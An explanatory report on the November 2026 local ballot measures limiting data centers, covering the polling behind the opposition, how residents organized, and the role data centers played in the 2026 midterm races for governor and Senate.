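# The November 2026 votes against data centers and OpenAI's National Community Compact

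## What are data centers, and why did so many Americans oppose them?

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Data centers have run the internet and cloud computing for decades, and in the last few years companies have built much larger ones to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. On November 3, 2026, American voters chose to limit data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Two days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its National Community Compact, a set of promises about future US sites that it will own and operate. By then, opposition had grown over about two years from scattered zoning fights into a national cause.

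The United States had more than 3,000 data centers operating in February 2026 and at least 1,500 more in development, according to the Pew Research Center's research summary *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026). While 87% of the existing centers are in urban areas, most of the new ones are going to rural areas. Many of the county boards and township meetings that had to judge a proposal in 2025 and 2026 were therefore probably judging their first.

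### Power, water and the people who decide

The industry measures a data center's size by the electric power it can draw. An ordinary one draws tens of megawatts (MW). The largest AI sites draw a gigawatt (GW) or more. A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large power plant. A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year would use about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as 800,000 American homes.

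Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, and water is a cheap way to remove it, so water use depends heavily on the cooling design. A gigawatt site that shed all its heat by evaporating water would lose about 9 million gallons a day, roughly what 100,000 Americans use at home. That is an upper limit, and many newer designs use far less because they recirculate water in a closed loop and cool it with fans, though this takes some extra electricity. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) noted critics' argument that even efficient systems can strain local water supplies at the scale of a large AI campus.

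A data center project usually involves five parties. The AI company wants the computing power but often does not own the building. A developer buys the land, seeks the permits, builds the data center, and then leases or sells it. The electric utility supplies the power and may have to build lines, substations or power plants first. A state utility commission approves the rates the utility charges all its customers. A city, county or township controls zoning, the rules on what anyone may build where.

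A county board can refuse a data center site but has no say over electricity rates. The state commission that sets those rates usually cannot move the site. Residents angry about their bills can mostly vote for the county board but have little access to the commission, which may partly explain why arguments about electricity kept coming up at zoning hearings.

### What people objected to

In April 2026, the polling company Gallup ran a web survey that let people give their reasons in their own words. Half of the opponents cited excessive use of resources, including 18% who cited water and 18% who cited energy (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026). About one in five cited the local quality of life, and a similar share cited economic harm such as higher utility bills.

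Opponents complained that utilities raise everyone's bills to recover what they spend to serve data centers. "It doesn't go to the developer," resident Lorraine McAvoy said of the cost of grid upgrades in 2025, in remarks that Fortune (2026) reprinted. At an event in upstate New York in August 2026, Geoff Doyle of the Town of Oneonta cited a bill of $250.13 in October 2025 and one of $528.57 in July 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Doyle blamed the state's roughly 135 data centers. A doubled bill is the sort of evidence neighbors remember, but two bills from one house can't show that data centers caused the increase, because July is air-conditioning season and rates go up for other reasons too.

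Water worried people most where it was already short. Clayton Tucker, who ran for Texas agriculture commissioner in 2026 on a pledge to fight data centers, told the Associated Press about meeting ranchers everywhere who saw the centers as a threat to their dwindling water supplies (ABC News, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, 2026).

Cooling fans and generators make noise day and night. Gallup groups noise with dirty air and water under pollution, which 16% of opponents mentioned in April 2026, so the poll doesn't show how many objected to noise itself. Futurism listed noise with power prices and water among the fears filling county meetings in rural America.

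Residents of Saline, Michigan, rallied on December 1, 2025, against building a $7 billion data center on local farmland, Common Dreams reported. The site is part of Stargate, the program through which OpenAI and its partners build AI data centers. Elsewhere, farmers became local heroes for turning down millions of dollars for their land, according to Futurism.

Jobs were another concern. A data center takes many workers to build but few to run. The share of Americans who thought data centers were mostly bad for local jobs rose from 15% in January 2026 to 24% in August, according to another Pew analysis, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026). This view was still much less common than the complaint about energy costs.

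Few permanent jobs make tax breaks harder to defend. States and localities often grant a developer a tax abatement, a reduction in tax meant to win the project. In the spring of 2025 lawmakers began taking some of these back, and the change contributed to the suspension of large projects in Minnesota and South Dakota, according to Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*. The same grievance made good campaign material in 2026. Sherrod Brown, running for the Senate in Ohio, accused the incumbent in an ad of giving away $2.5 billion to the companies behind a huge site in Wood County, as Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) recounted. (The figure is the ad's, and a campaign ad is not an audit.)

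The last objection is to secrecy. Developers have asked local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid them to discuss a project. One ordinary reason is that land prices rise when sellers learn who is buying. But residents may first hear of a gigawatt data center after their own representatives have been discussing it with the company for months. The practice was common enough that in November 2026 OpenAI said it was moving away from requiring public officials to sign NDAs, with limited exceptions, as TechRadar's *OpenAI wants to build more AI data centers* reported.

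### The case for building them

Supporters first argue that a data center, full of expensive machines, can add a great deal to a county's tax base while adding no children to its schools and little traffic to its roads. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, warned after the election that communities with moratoriums could miss out on that revenue and on direct payments from technology companies. He also argued, in the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, that data centers encourage investment in American manufacturing.

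Construction work is the benefit the public sees most readily. Among people who told Gallup they would favor a local data center, 55% mentioned job opportunities and 13% mentioned tax revenue. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) found that in January 2026 more Americans overall thought data centers were mostly good than mostly bad for local jobs (25% to 15%) and local tax revenue (23% to 12%).

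A less familiar argument, which contradicts the complaint about bills, is that data centers can lower other customers' rates by sharing the grid's fixed costs. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its existing lines and plants and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, for a fixed cost of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and requires no new construction, the fixed cost falls to 8 cents and everyone else pays less. But if serving the data center requires $50 million a year of new equipment, and the utility spreads that cost over all its customers, the fixed cost rises to 12 cents. Either side can therefore be right about a given place, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for the additions.

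Some supporters also make a national case. The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia argues in its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) that American security will depend on data centers. President Trump made a local argument in August 2026, writing, as quoted by Newsweek, that a community would refuse a data center only if it wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

### What the polls found

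Gallup first asked about data centers in a survey of US adults conducted March 2–18, 2026, and published on May 13. It asked whether people would favor or oppose, strongly or somewhat, "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" technology. Of all respondents, 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and only 7% were strongly in favor. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

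One survey gives no trend. Three other pollsters asked more than once:

| Pollster | People asked | Opposed to a local data center |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research (2026) | Voters | 26% in March 2025; 52% in December 2025; 65% in April 2026 |
| Heatmap Pro, reported by Common Dreams | Americans | 42% in August 2025; 75% in August 2026 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* | Adult citizens | 49% in February–March 2026; 61% in June–July 2026 |

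The polls found different levels of opposition, and some of the difference must come from how the pollsters asked the question. Annenberg, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, let its 1,320 respondents say that they neither supported nor opposed new data centers, and 25% did. Gallup didn't offer that option. The pollsters agree on the direction, and Annenberg's 12-point rise in opposition over four months is well outside its margin of error of 3.5 points for the full sample. By the summer, only 14% of its respondents supported new data centers.

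Opposition crosses party lines but is stronger among Democrats. Annenberg found majorities against local data centers among Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%). Gallup also found majorities opposed in every party group, with the parties differing mainly in intensity; 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans. A Politico/Public First poll from July 2026 asked about development within 3 miles of home and found 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposed but just 33% of Donald Trump's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Whether most Republicans are opposed therefore depends on the poll, but none of these polls found Republicans keen on data centers.

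People who had heard more about data centers were more hostile to them, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone does not explain the opposition. In Pew's January survey of 8,512 adults, 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot may, however, have heard a lot of bad news. A quarter of Pew's respondents had heard nothing about data centers, and few respondents in CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) claimed to know a lot about them. By Pew's next survey, of 10,548 adults between July 20 and August 9, half of the public thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38%, and the share who thought they were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby had risen from 30% to 49%.

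Distrust of the AI industry may well explain why data centers were less popular than warehouses to begin with, but it does not explain why opposition rose during 2026. The National Security Institute ran a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. It concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but judge data centers by their view of the AI industry as a whole. In Annenberg's surveys, however, respondents' expectations of AI hardly changed between spring and summer, while opposition to local data centers jumped. Heavy users of AI were also about as opposed (60%) as people who never used it (64%). Bills, water and the number of new proposals look like better explanations for the rise.

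### How the opposition organized

The most quoted count of local resistance comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Its first report, in early 2025, listed 142 activist groups in 24 states. By June 2025 the count had reached 188. That spring quarter, Data Center Watch recorded 20 blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion, more than the total in its earlier records, which went back to 2023. The total for all of 2025 was more than $150 billion. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* described opposition moving from planning boards into legislatures, courts and utility regulation.

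The first three months of 2026 were the peak so far. At least 75 projects worth about $130 billion were blocked or delayed, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, and Fortune reported that the number of active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 at the end of March. State legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in six weeks. Legislators in 14 states proposed a statewide moratorium, which stops approvals for a set time, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. In the next quarter, the number of blocked or delayed projects fell to 45, worth $68 billion, while the number of groups rose slightly to 843. TechSpot noted, however, that those 45 were more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch had begun tracking in that period.

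These totals combine projects that were blocked with projects that were only delayed. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) looked at the first report and noted that many delays came from permitting or regulatory changes, and that some companies that withdrew a project had simply proposed a similar one nearby. Relae, a climate company, counts only projects stopped after community opposition. It found 16 in July–September 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five. Relae's count is much lower than 75, but the opponents' success in these cases is less open to dispute.

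Caltech researchers listed local moratoriums in heavily Democratic counties, such as DeKalb County in Georgia, and heavily Republican ones, such as Starke County in Indiana. They also noted that both Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida had spoken against data centers. By the autumn of 2026, New York State had launched a moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centers, the industry's term for the very largest, and Cleveland's council had approved a temporary pause on new standalone ones. Data Center Watch (2026) explained in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that such pauses gave officials time to write rules on land, water and electricity before anyone filed a plan.

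## What did voters decide in the 41 local ballot measures?

Until the autumn of 2026, most opponents of data centers had focused on persuading officials. On November 3, in a few dozen places, they could take their case to voters instead. A local ballot measure puts a question to the voters of one city, village, township or county. Residents can often force such a vote by collecting signatures, either to propose a new rule (an initiative) or to challenge a decision officials have already made (a referendum). Officials can also put a question on the ballot themselves.

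Voters took the side of limiting data centers in 40 of the 41 measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. They approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a restriction.

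| Result | Kind of measure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved | Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved | Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved | Zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Approved | Non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | Illinois |
| Approved | Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
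| Approved | Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio |
| Defeated | Non-binding statement for data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Defeated | Rezoning that would allow data centers | 4 | Ohio |
| Defeated | Permission for data centers on one tract of land | 1 | Nevada |
| Defeated | Terms for negotiating with a data center company | 1 | Ohio |
| Defeated | Extra review of large projects (the exception) | 1 | North Dakota |

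Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, Illinois had seven, Maine had four, Kansas had three, and the other six states had one each. Just over half of a result treated as national therefore came from Ohio.

Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, meaning they recorded voters' opinion without changing the law. These included all seven in Illinois and the only one in New Jersey, so two of the ten states had no binding measures.

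The 17 bans are the largest group. Bonatesta counts a ban as partial if it has even narrow exceptions, or if it covers only large data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in five Ohio towns, while Bonatesta counts three. Some of the confusion may come from a shared template, a proposed state constitutional amendment against data centers of more than 25 MW. Nine Ohio communities passed initiatives based on it, according to *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*, an Ohio Capital Journal story in The Highland County Press. A 25 MW limit allows a modest data center of the older sort but excludes anything on the scale of the AI sites people were fighting over, so a partial ban of this kind blocks those sites about as well as a full one.

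### How large were the margins?

Voters backed restrictions in 40 of the 41 measures. *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026) put the average vote for restrictions at 75%, so about one voter in four opposed them.

The Ohio Capital Journal story and *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported some individual results from Ohio. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reported Harwood's result.

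| Place | Residents, roughly | Question | Vote on the limiting side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry, Ohio | 1,600 | Financial guarantees and noise limits in return for tax breaks | Over 87% |
| Trenton, Ohio | 13,000 | Ban | 80% |
| Wilmington, Ohio | 13,000 | Rezoning of four sites | About 80% |
| Piqua, Ohio | 20,000 | Ban | About 67% |
| Harwood, North Dakota | 940 | Extra review of large projects | 24% |

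The mildest of the Ohio measures in this table, Perry's, won the most votes. It requires a developer who wants a local tax break to accept noise limits and back its promises of tax revenue with a bond, which works somewhat like an insurance policy. In Piqua, a third of the voters opposed a ban, but the majority recalled three city commissioners on the same day for approving a data center for Meta, the owner of Facebook. Five results are too few to prove a pattern, but they are what one would expect if some people want data centers on stricter terms and others don't want them at all.

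These are small places, and the "40 of 41" count gives a village of 1,600 the same weight as a city. But Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, reported record turnout in Ohio. With races for governor and US senator on the same ballot, a few dozen committed activists could not have carried these measures by themselves.

Several of the Ohio votes were about specific projects. In Trenton, organizers hoped to keep out an 18-building campus for Amazon's cloud business, although the ban probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus already under construction nearby. Sunbury's voters passed a 25 MW limit with another possible Amazon project in mind. Upper Sandusky, a farm-country town of fewer than 7,000 people, had learned in June of a nearly $1 billion proposal for a data center next to its own 150 MW gas-fired power plant.

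The Ashville vote is harder to interpret. Rogelberg wrote that residents had voted to block a campus already under construction. But according to Bonatesta, they rejected a village resolution summarizing the terms for negotiations with EdgeConneX, a data center company. Rejecting negotiating terms clearly shows displeasure, but it is not the same as stopping construction.

### Grove City and Janesville: build it if you can win a vote

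Two of the measures require large projects to win the approval of voters as well as officials.

Grove City, a suburb of Columbus with about 41,000 people, approved Issue 28, an amendment to the city charter. A development now needs approval in a citywide vote if it would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The amendment also sets enforceable standards for a development's effects on the community. Geniusz (2026), in *Grove City approves Issue 28 to force votes on developments*, described it as a measure to thwart data centers. The obvious target was a campus of at least six server warehouses that a company called Headwaters wanted to build in the city.

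The text covers any development, however. Before the vote, *Grove City's Issue 28 seeks to prevent development* (Geniusz, 2026) reported opponents' argument that the measure could hold back other kinds of growth. Some arithmetic supports them. At the 20 MW electricity limit, even a data center cooled entirely by evaporation would lose only about 180,000 gallons of water a day, far less than the 500,000 that would trigger a vote. The water limit can therefore matter only for other industries, such as a large food or drinks plant. The 50-acre limit could also apply to a big warehouse park. Voters who wanted to stop one campus may one day have to vote on these other projects too.

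The measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, a city of about 66,000, covers only the undeveloped GM/JATCO site, part of which once belonged to a General Motors plant. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, the city must get voters' approval before it leases, sells or transfers the site, or approves its development, if the project's total cost exceeds $450 million. Trapnell's summary, that any development above that price now needs a vote, is too broad.

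Janesville's $450 million price limit is a clever way to target data centers without naming them. The Upper Sandusky proposal, which is small for an AI data center, would cost about twice the limit, and the Stargate site in Saline, Michigan, would cost about 15 times the limit. Few other projects that might go on an old factory site cost that much, but a large new factory could, and a city that lost its car plant might not want to deter one.

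It is fair to call both measures restrictions, because winning an election is slower and riskier for a developer than persuading a council. But neither city rejected data centers altogether, since a developer can still win approval by offering terms that most voters like.

### Boulder City: officials ask, and voters refuse

Boulder City, Nevada, is a town of about 15,000 near Hoover Dam. Its officials put Question 1 on the ballot themselves, to ask whether data centers should become an approved land use in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area. Energy companies already run large solar farms in the desert valley. Voters said no, and data centers stayed off the list of approved uses.

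This result is better evidence of public opinion than most of the Ohio results, because opponents did not have to petition for the vote and the buildings would not have been near anyone's home. Noise and the loss of farmland are therefore poor explanations for the result. Concern about water in the Nevada desert and general distrust of the industry are likelier ones, but without a poll of the town's voters, nobody can say which mattered more.

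### Did Harwood vote for data centers?

Harwood, about ten miles from Fargo, was briefly known as the one town that supported data centers. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) ran in Fortune under a headline saying that the town had "voted in favor of data centers", and Greenwood's headline in Newsweek used nearly the same wording.

Harwood voters rejected a proposed amendment to the city charter by 325 votes to 105. The amendment would have set procedures for approving large industrial projects, including data centers. Before approving one, the city would have had to get an independent professional review of the technical information, make more of that information public, hold at least one public hearing and issue written findings backed by substantial evidence. KFGO's *Proposed Harwood charter amendment looking to make industrial negotiations more transparent*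 (2026) described the amendment in the same terms in September.

In September 2025, Harwood's city council rezoned 320 acres of farmland so that Applied Digital, a Texas company, could build a multibillion-dollar data center. Construction was well under way by the time of the vote. The amendment would not have affected that site, so residents who opposed the project could not stop it by voting yes. Residents could also vote no because they thought the city had enough paperwork, without having any view about data centers.

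People on both sides of the local campaign rejected the national interpretation of the result. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the amendment, objected to treating the vote as a simple referendum on data centers. Voices of Harwood, the residents' group that pushed for the amendment, blamed its defeat largely on the opposing campaign, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Their agreement is somewhat more credible because the two sides had opposite reasons to spin the result.

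The headline still has some merit. If living beside a construction site had turned most of Harwood against the industry, the amendment was the obvious way to show it, and three-quarters of the voters did not vote for it. That is decent evidence that most of the town had not turned against the industry, but weak evidence that people there wanted another data center, because nobody asked them about that.

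Some of the 40 call for the same caution as Harwood's "no", which is weak evidence of how voters there view data centers. A "yes" to a general rule about large developments also needs local evidence before it counts as a vote against data centers. Grove City's amendment is such a rule, and it counts mainly because its backers wrote it to stop a data center. The 17 bans don't need this extra evidence.

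### How much did the choice of places matter?

The communities that voted on data centers were not a random sample. Of the 38 measures on Ballotpedia's 2026 list in September, 31 came from citizens' petitions and seven from local governments (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*). A petition takes volunteers, a grievance and usually a proposed project, so a town that is content with its data center, or has never thought about one, doesn't hold a vote. In Ohio, the measures arose where residents and city leaders disagreed, according to Geniusz (2026), in *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots*. None of the 41 measures was in Virginia, the country's biggest data center hub, or Texas.

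Some petitions against data centers never led to a vote. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. But some places where opponents were strong didn't vote either. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed its data center ordinance after residents submitted 700 signatures, which made a vote unnecessary. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data center were not open to a referendum.

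The 13 defeated measures would have favored data centers, but they mostly don't answer this objection. Four of them were in Wilmington, where opponents filed 1,529 signatures to overturn the rezoning of land for a proposed $6 billion data center. Voters decided whether to uphold the rezoning, so the measures were nominally pro-development, but the people who forced the vote wanted them to fail. Ashville's vote was also a referendum.

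Voters approved 27 measures where a yes vote meant limiting data centers and rejected 13 where a no vote did, so they were not simply approving whatever was on the ballot or rejecting whatever confused them. The polling firm Redbud Consulting designed its results tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, to let readers make this comparison by sorting the measures according to what a yes vote would do.

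The side favoring limits also won all six votes held earlier in 2026. The first was in April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, the home of a Stargate site. Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval for any large tax incremental district, which uses future growth in an area's property taxes to pay for its development. Krawczyk, in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*, described the vote as a response to unwanted construction.

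In June, Monterey Park, California, voted on a permanent ban. The city has 60,000 people and is less than ten miles from downtown Los Angeles, so it is larger and far more urban than most of the Ohio towns. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) calls the ban the first of its kind in the state. It passed by 86% to 14%, even though at least one data center was nearly ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*. As in Boulder City, officials had put the question on the ballot. Michigan's only measure, on rezoning farmland for a data center in Augusta Township, also appears to have been among the six.

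These earlier votes were selected in much the same way as the November ones, so they add cases without removing the bias. A better check is to compare the votes with polls, which sample people everywhere. Gallup found 71% opposed to a local data center. In October a Bowling Green State University poll, which Trapnell cited, found 71% of Ohioans in favor of a temporary ban on new ones. Annenberg's summer survey works out to about 81% opposed among people who took a side. The average vote for restrictions was 75%, within the range of the poll figures. It should have been well above them if the places that voted were much more hostile to data centers than the rest of the country.

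The comparison is rough, because a poll question about a hypothetical data center differs from a vote on a charter amendment. Still, it suggests that the selection effect does much more to explain which towns held votes than to explain the results. If about three-quarters of the public leans one way, that side will win nearly every local vote, even in fairly ordinary towns. The most likely exceptions are places that depend on data centers for tax revenue or jobs, and few of those have held a vote.

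### Do the headlines hold up?

Press coverage used strong language. In Curi's headline, voters "pummeled data centers 43-1", and the story quoted the phrase "AI earthquake". Other headlines included *OpenAI Hears Voters’ Overwhelming Rebuke To Data Centers, Vows to Build More* (Landymore, 2026) and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). These are fair descriptions of how the votes split.

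Ballotpedia counts 41 measures, Curi 44, and Fortune, as quoted in Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026), 45. The totals probably differ because people disagree about what counts as a data center measure. Redbud Consulting, for instance, includes a measure only if the question itself is about data centers or if it is a voter-approval rule written to stop one. In every count, voters sided against data centers on all but one measure, the same one each time. Ballotpedia's total was still 41 in mid-November, when McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026) reported that voters had sided against data centers on 46 of the year's 47 measures, with four more votes due in December.

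Of the 41 measures, 28 would have limited or opposed data centers, and 27 of those passed. Some coverage got this wrong. CNBC, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), wrote that all 41 measures would place restrictions on data centers. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) wrote that 40 of 41 initiatives to limit or ban them had passed.

Betz wrote that voters "across 10 states" had backed restrictions, but North Dakota's only measure failed. The phrase could also suggest that whole states had voted, when all 41 measures were local. A proposed constitutional amendment in Ohio came closest to a statewide vote, but in June its backers had 76,626 of the 413,000 signatures they needed, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026). They are now aiming for 2027 instead. Communities in only five states passed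 bans on data centers: California, Florida, Kansas, Maine and Ohio.

Voters rejected data centers almost everywhere that the question came up, but it came up in few places. Wilmington alone accounts for four of the 41 measures, so they came from at most 38 places, in a country with more than 35,000 cities, villages and townships. Fortune's introduction to Gioino (2026), *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, uses the phrase "almost everywhere", which is accurate only for those places. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) gives about the right number of towns, though most of them voted on general rules or opinions and not on a particular project.

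Seventeen of the 27 measures that passed were bans, and the Ohio template targeted the largest sites. Six others involved financial guarantees, temporary moratoriums or public approval of large projects. The Washington Post pointed to these three kinds of measure in an editorial, summarized by The Week, which argued that voters had not rejected data centers and were "demanding better terms". Perry, Grove City and Janesville left developers something to negotiate, but most of the communities that passed a binding measure did not.

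## How far did data centers decide the races for office?

On the day voters decided 41 local measures on data centers, Americans also elected a new Congress, and 36 states chose governors. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with 259 House seats and 54 Senate seats as of November 6, when some states were still counting. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, called it the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Democrats also took five governorships from Republicans, in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Several of these states are data center hotspots.

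In the 34 governors' races that the Associated Press (AP) had called, Data Center Watch found that 32 winners supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centers, including 12 who supported bans or moratoriums, ABC News reported. Climate Power, a clean energy advocacy group, counted nine newly elected Democratic governors who had promised to make data centers use clean energy and cover their own costs, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026).

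The count of 32 is better evidence of how far politicians had moved than of the choices voters had. Even a governor who only wants data centers to pay for their own power lines would count as supporting "stronger regulation." Some of the 32 are Republicans, unless the party won two or fewer of the 34 races. At least one prominent loser, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, would also have counted as a supporter.

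### The advertising

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, which ABC News cited. Newsweek put spending on anti-data-center ads at $140 million.

The smaller figure almost certainly comes from AdImpact too. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported on October 31 that Democrats had spent $140 million on ads about data centers during the general election, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. Newsweek's figure therefore leaves out Republican spending, the primaries and the last days of the campaign.

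These omissions may not explain the whole difference. At a ratio of three to one, the Democratic share of $380 million would be about $285 million, twice Newsweek's figure. A few more days of advertising could hardly have doubled the total. AdImpact was probably also counting a wider class of ads. An ad about electricity bills that mentions data centers for three seconds would count in full toward its total.

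Climate Power's memo, also citing AdImpact, gave a third total, $311 million. The group published it more than two weeks after the AP story, so the lower figure probably reflects a narrower definition rather than an earlier cutoff. MediaPost's *Politicians Ramp Up Ad Spend Against Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026) had reported only $7.6 million by early September.

| Reported by | What AdImpact counted | Total | Democrats | Republicans |
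|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaPost | TV ads related to data centers, to early September | $7.6 million | Not given | Not given |
| Otterbein and Thompson | Ads about data centers in the general election, to late October | $173 million | $140 million | $28 million |
| NJTODAY.NEWS | Ads mentioning AI data centers, in 137 races | $311 million | $234 million | $71 million |
| ABC News | TV ads mentioning data centers | Over $380 million | More than three times the Republican sum | Not given |

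Even allowing for the different definitions, most of the money must have come in the last two months. Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania accounted for over half of the $173 million. In one state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs, the parties spent more than $4 million, split about evenly between them. Almost all the ads were negative, whichever party paid for them. When Otterbein and Thompson asked AdImpact for a commercial that made an overtly positive case for data centers, the firm could not identify one.

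Campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so this spending is some evidence that the message worked. *The AI Election* (2026), by the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, relies on this argument. It found 136 races with ads on AI or on holding technology companies to account, and reported that some estimates put the spending at about $60 million. But operatives in both parties told the New York Post just before the election that attacks on data centers were doing poorly with voters, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). An ad that tests well in August can lose its effect by November, especially if the other side starts making the same promise.

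### Four races

**Texas governor.** Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, beat Abbott after promising to freeze data center development until lawmakers added protections for residents, according to Herrera's *After the midterms, Big Tech's AI data center problem is only getting bigger* (2026). Texas has more than 400 data centers and more planned than any other state. Abbott had once called Texas "the epicenter of AI development". Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that after Hinojosa called it the "wild west of data centers", Abbott pushed to restrict them in rural communities and end their tax incentives. He also publicized an earlier directive that had paused projects seeking a connection to the grid, according to Northeastern University's *Republicans turn on data centers after GOP warns of election risk*. By autumn both candidates wanted tighter rules, but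 only Hinojosa had promised a general freeze.

Texans also elected a Democratic senator and their first Democratic agriculture commissioner since 1986, Clayton Tucker. Tucker told the AP that the pledge to fight data centers had been critical to his victory. He may be right, since water for ranchers is an important part of that job. But when most of a ticket wins, it is hard for any one candidate to know which promise decided the race.

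The Ohio Senate race had the clearest link between data centers and a candidate's record. As lieutenant governor, Jon Husted had supported tax breaks for data centers and called them a tremendous economic opportunity, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. Former senator Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Democrats spent nearly $28 million on data center ads in the state, and Republicans spent nothing.

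In August the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, sent AI companies a private memo about the race. It called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", more than any other issue. A private admission from a Republican committee is stronger evidence than a public claim from a Democrat. But the committee had a reason to exaggerate, because it was asking for money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the memo as a desperate plea for the industry to pay for an advertising campaign.

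Husted sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to keep households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers require. When asked about his apparent change of position, Husted said, "It's not really a shift" (MPR News, 2026). The bill failed to pass, so Husted went into the election with only a proposal to answer Brown's ads. Brown won by about five points.

**South Carolina senator.** Annie Andrews, a Democrat and a doctor, ran ads that called the Republican senator, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as a puppet of President Trump who cared more about promoting his data center than about the cost of living. Graham had taken $4.5 million from AI interests, among the largest sums of the election cycle. Andrews won, and Newsweek called her victory one of the most shocking of the night. This race is weaker evidence than Ohio's because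 the attack also involved Trump, campaign money and prices, so it could have worked even if voters cared little about data centers.

**Wisconsin governor.** Republican Tom Tiffany ran ads against "data center David Crowley", his Democratic opponent, who at first opposed any moratorium. Under that pressure, Crowley came out for a moratorium and for abolishing the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Crowley won, so hostility to data centers probably didn't decide the race by itself, since Tiffany had taken up the issue first and should have gained from it. More plausibly, Crowley's change of position removed Tiffany's advantage on the issue, and other things then decided the result.

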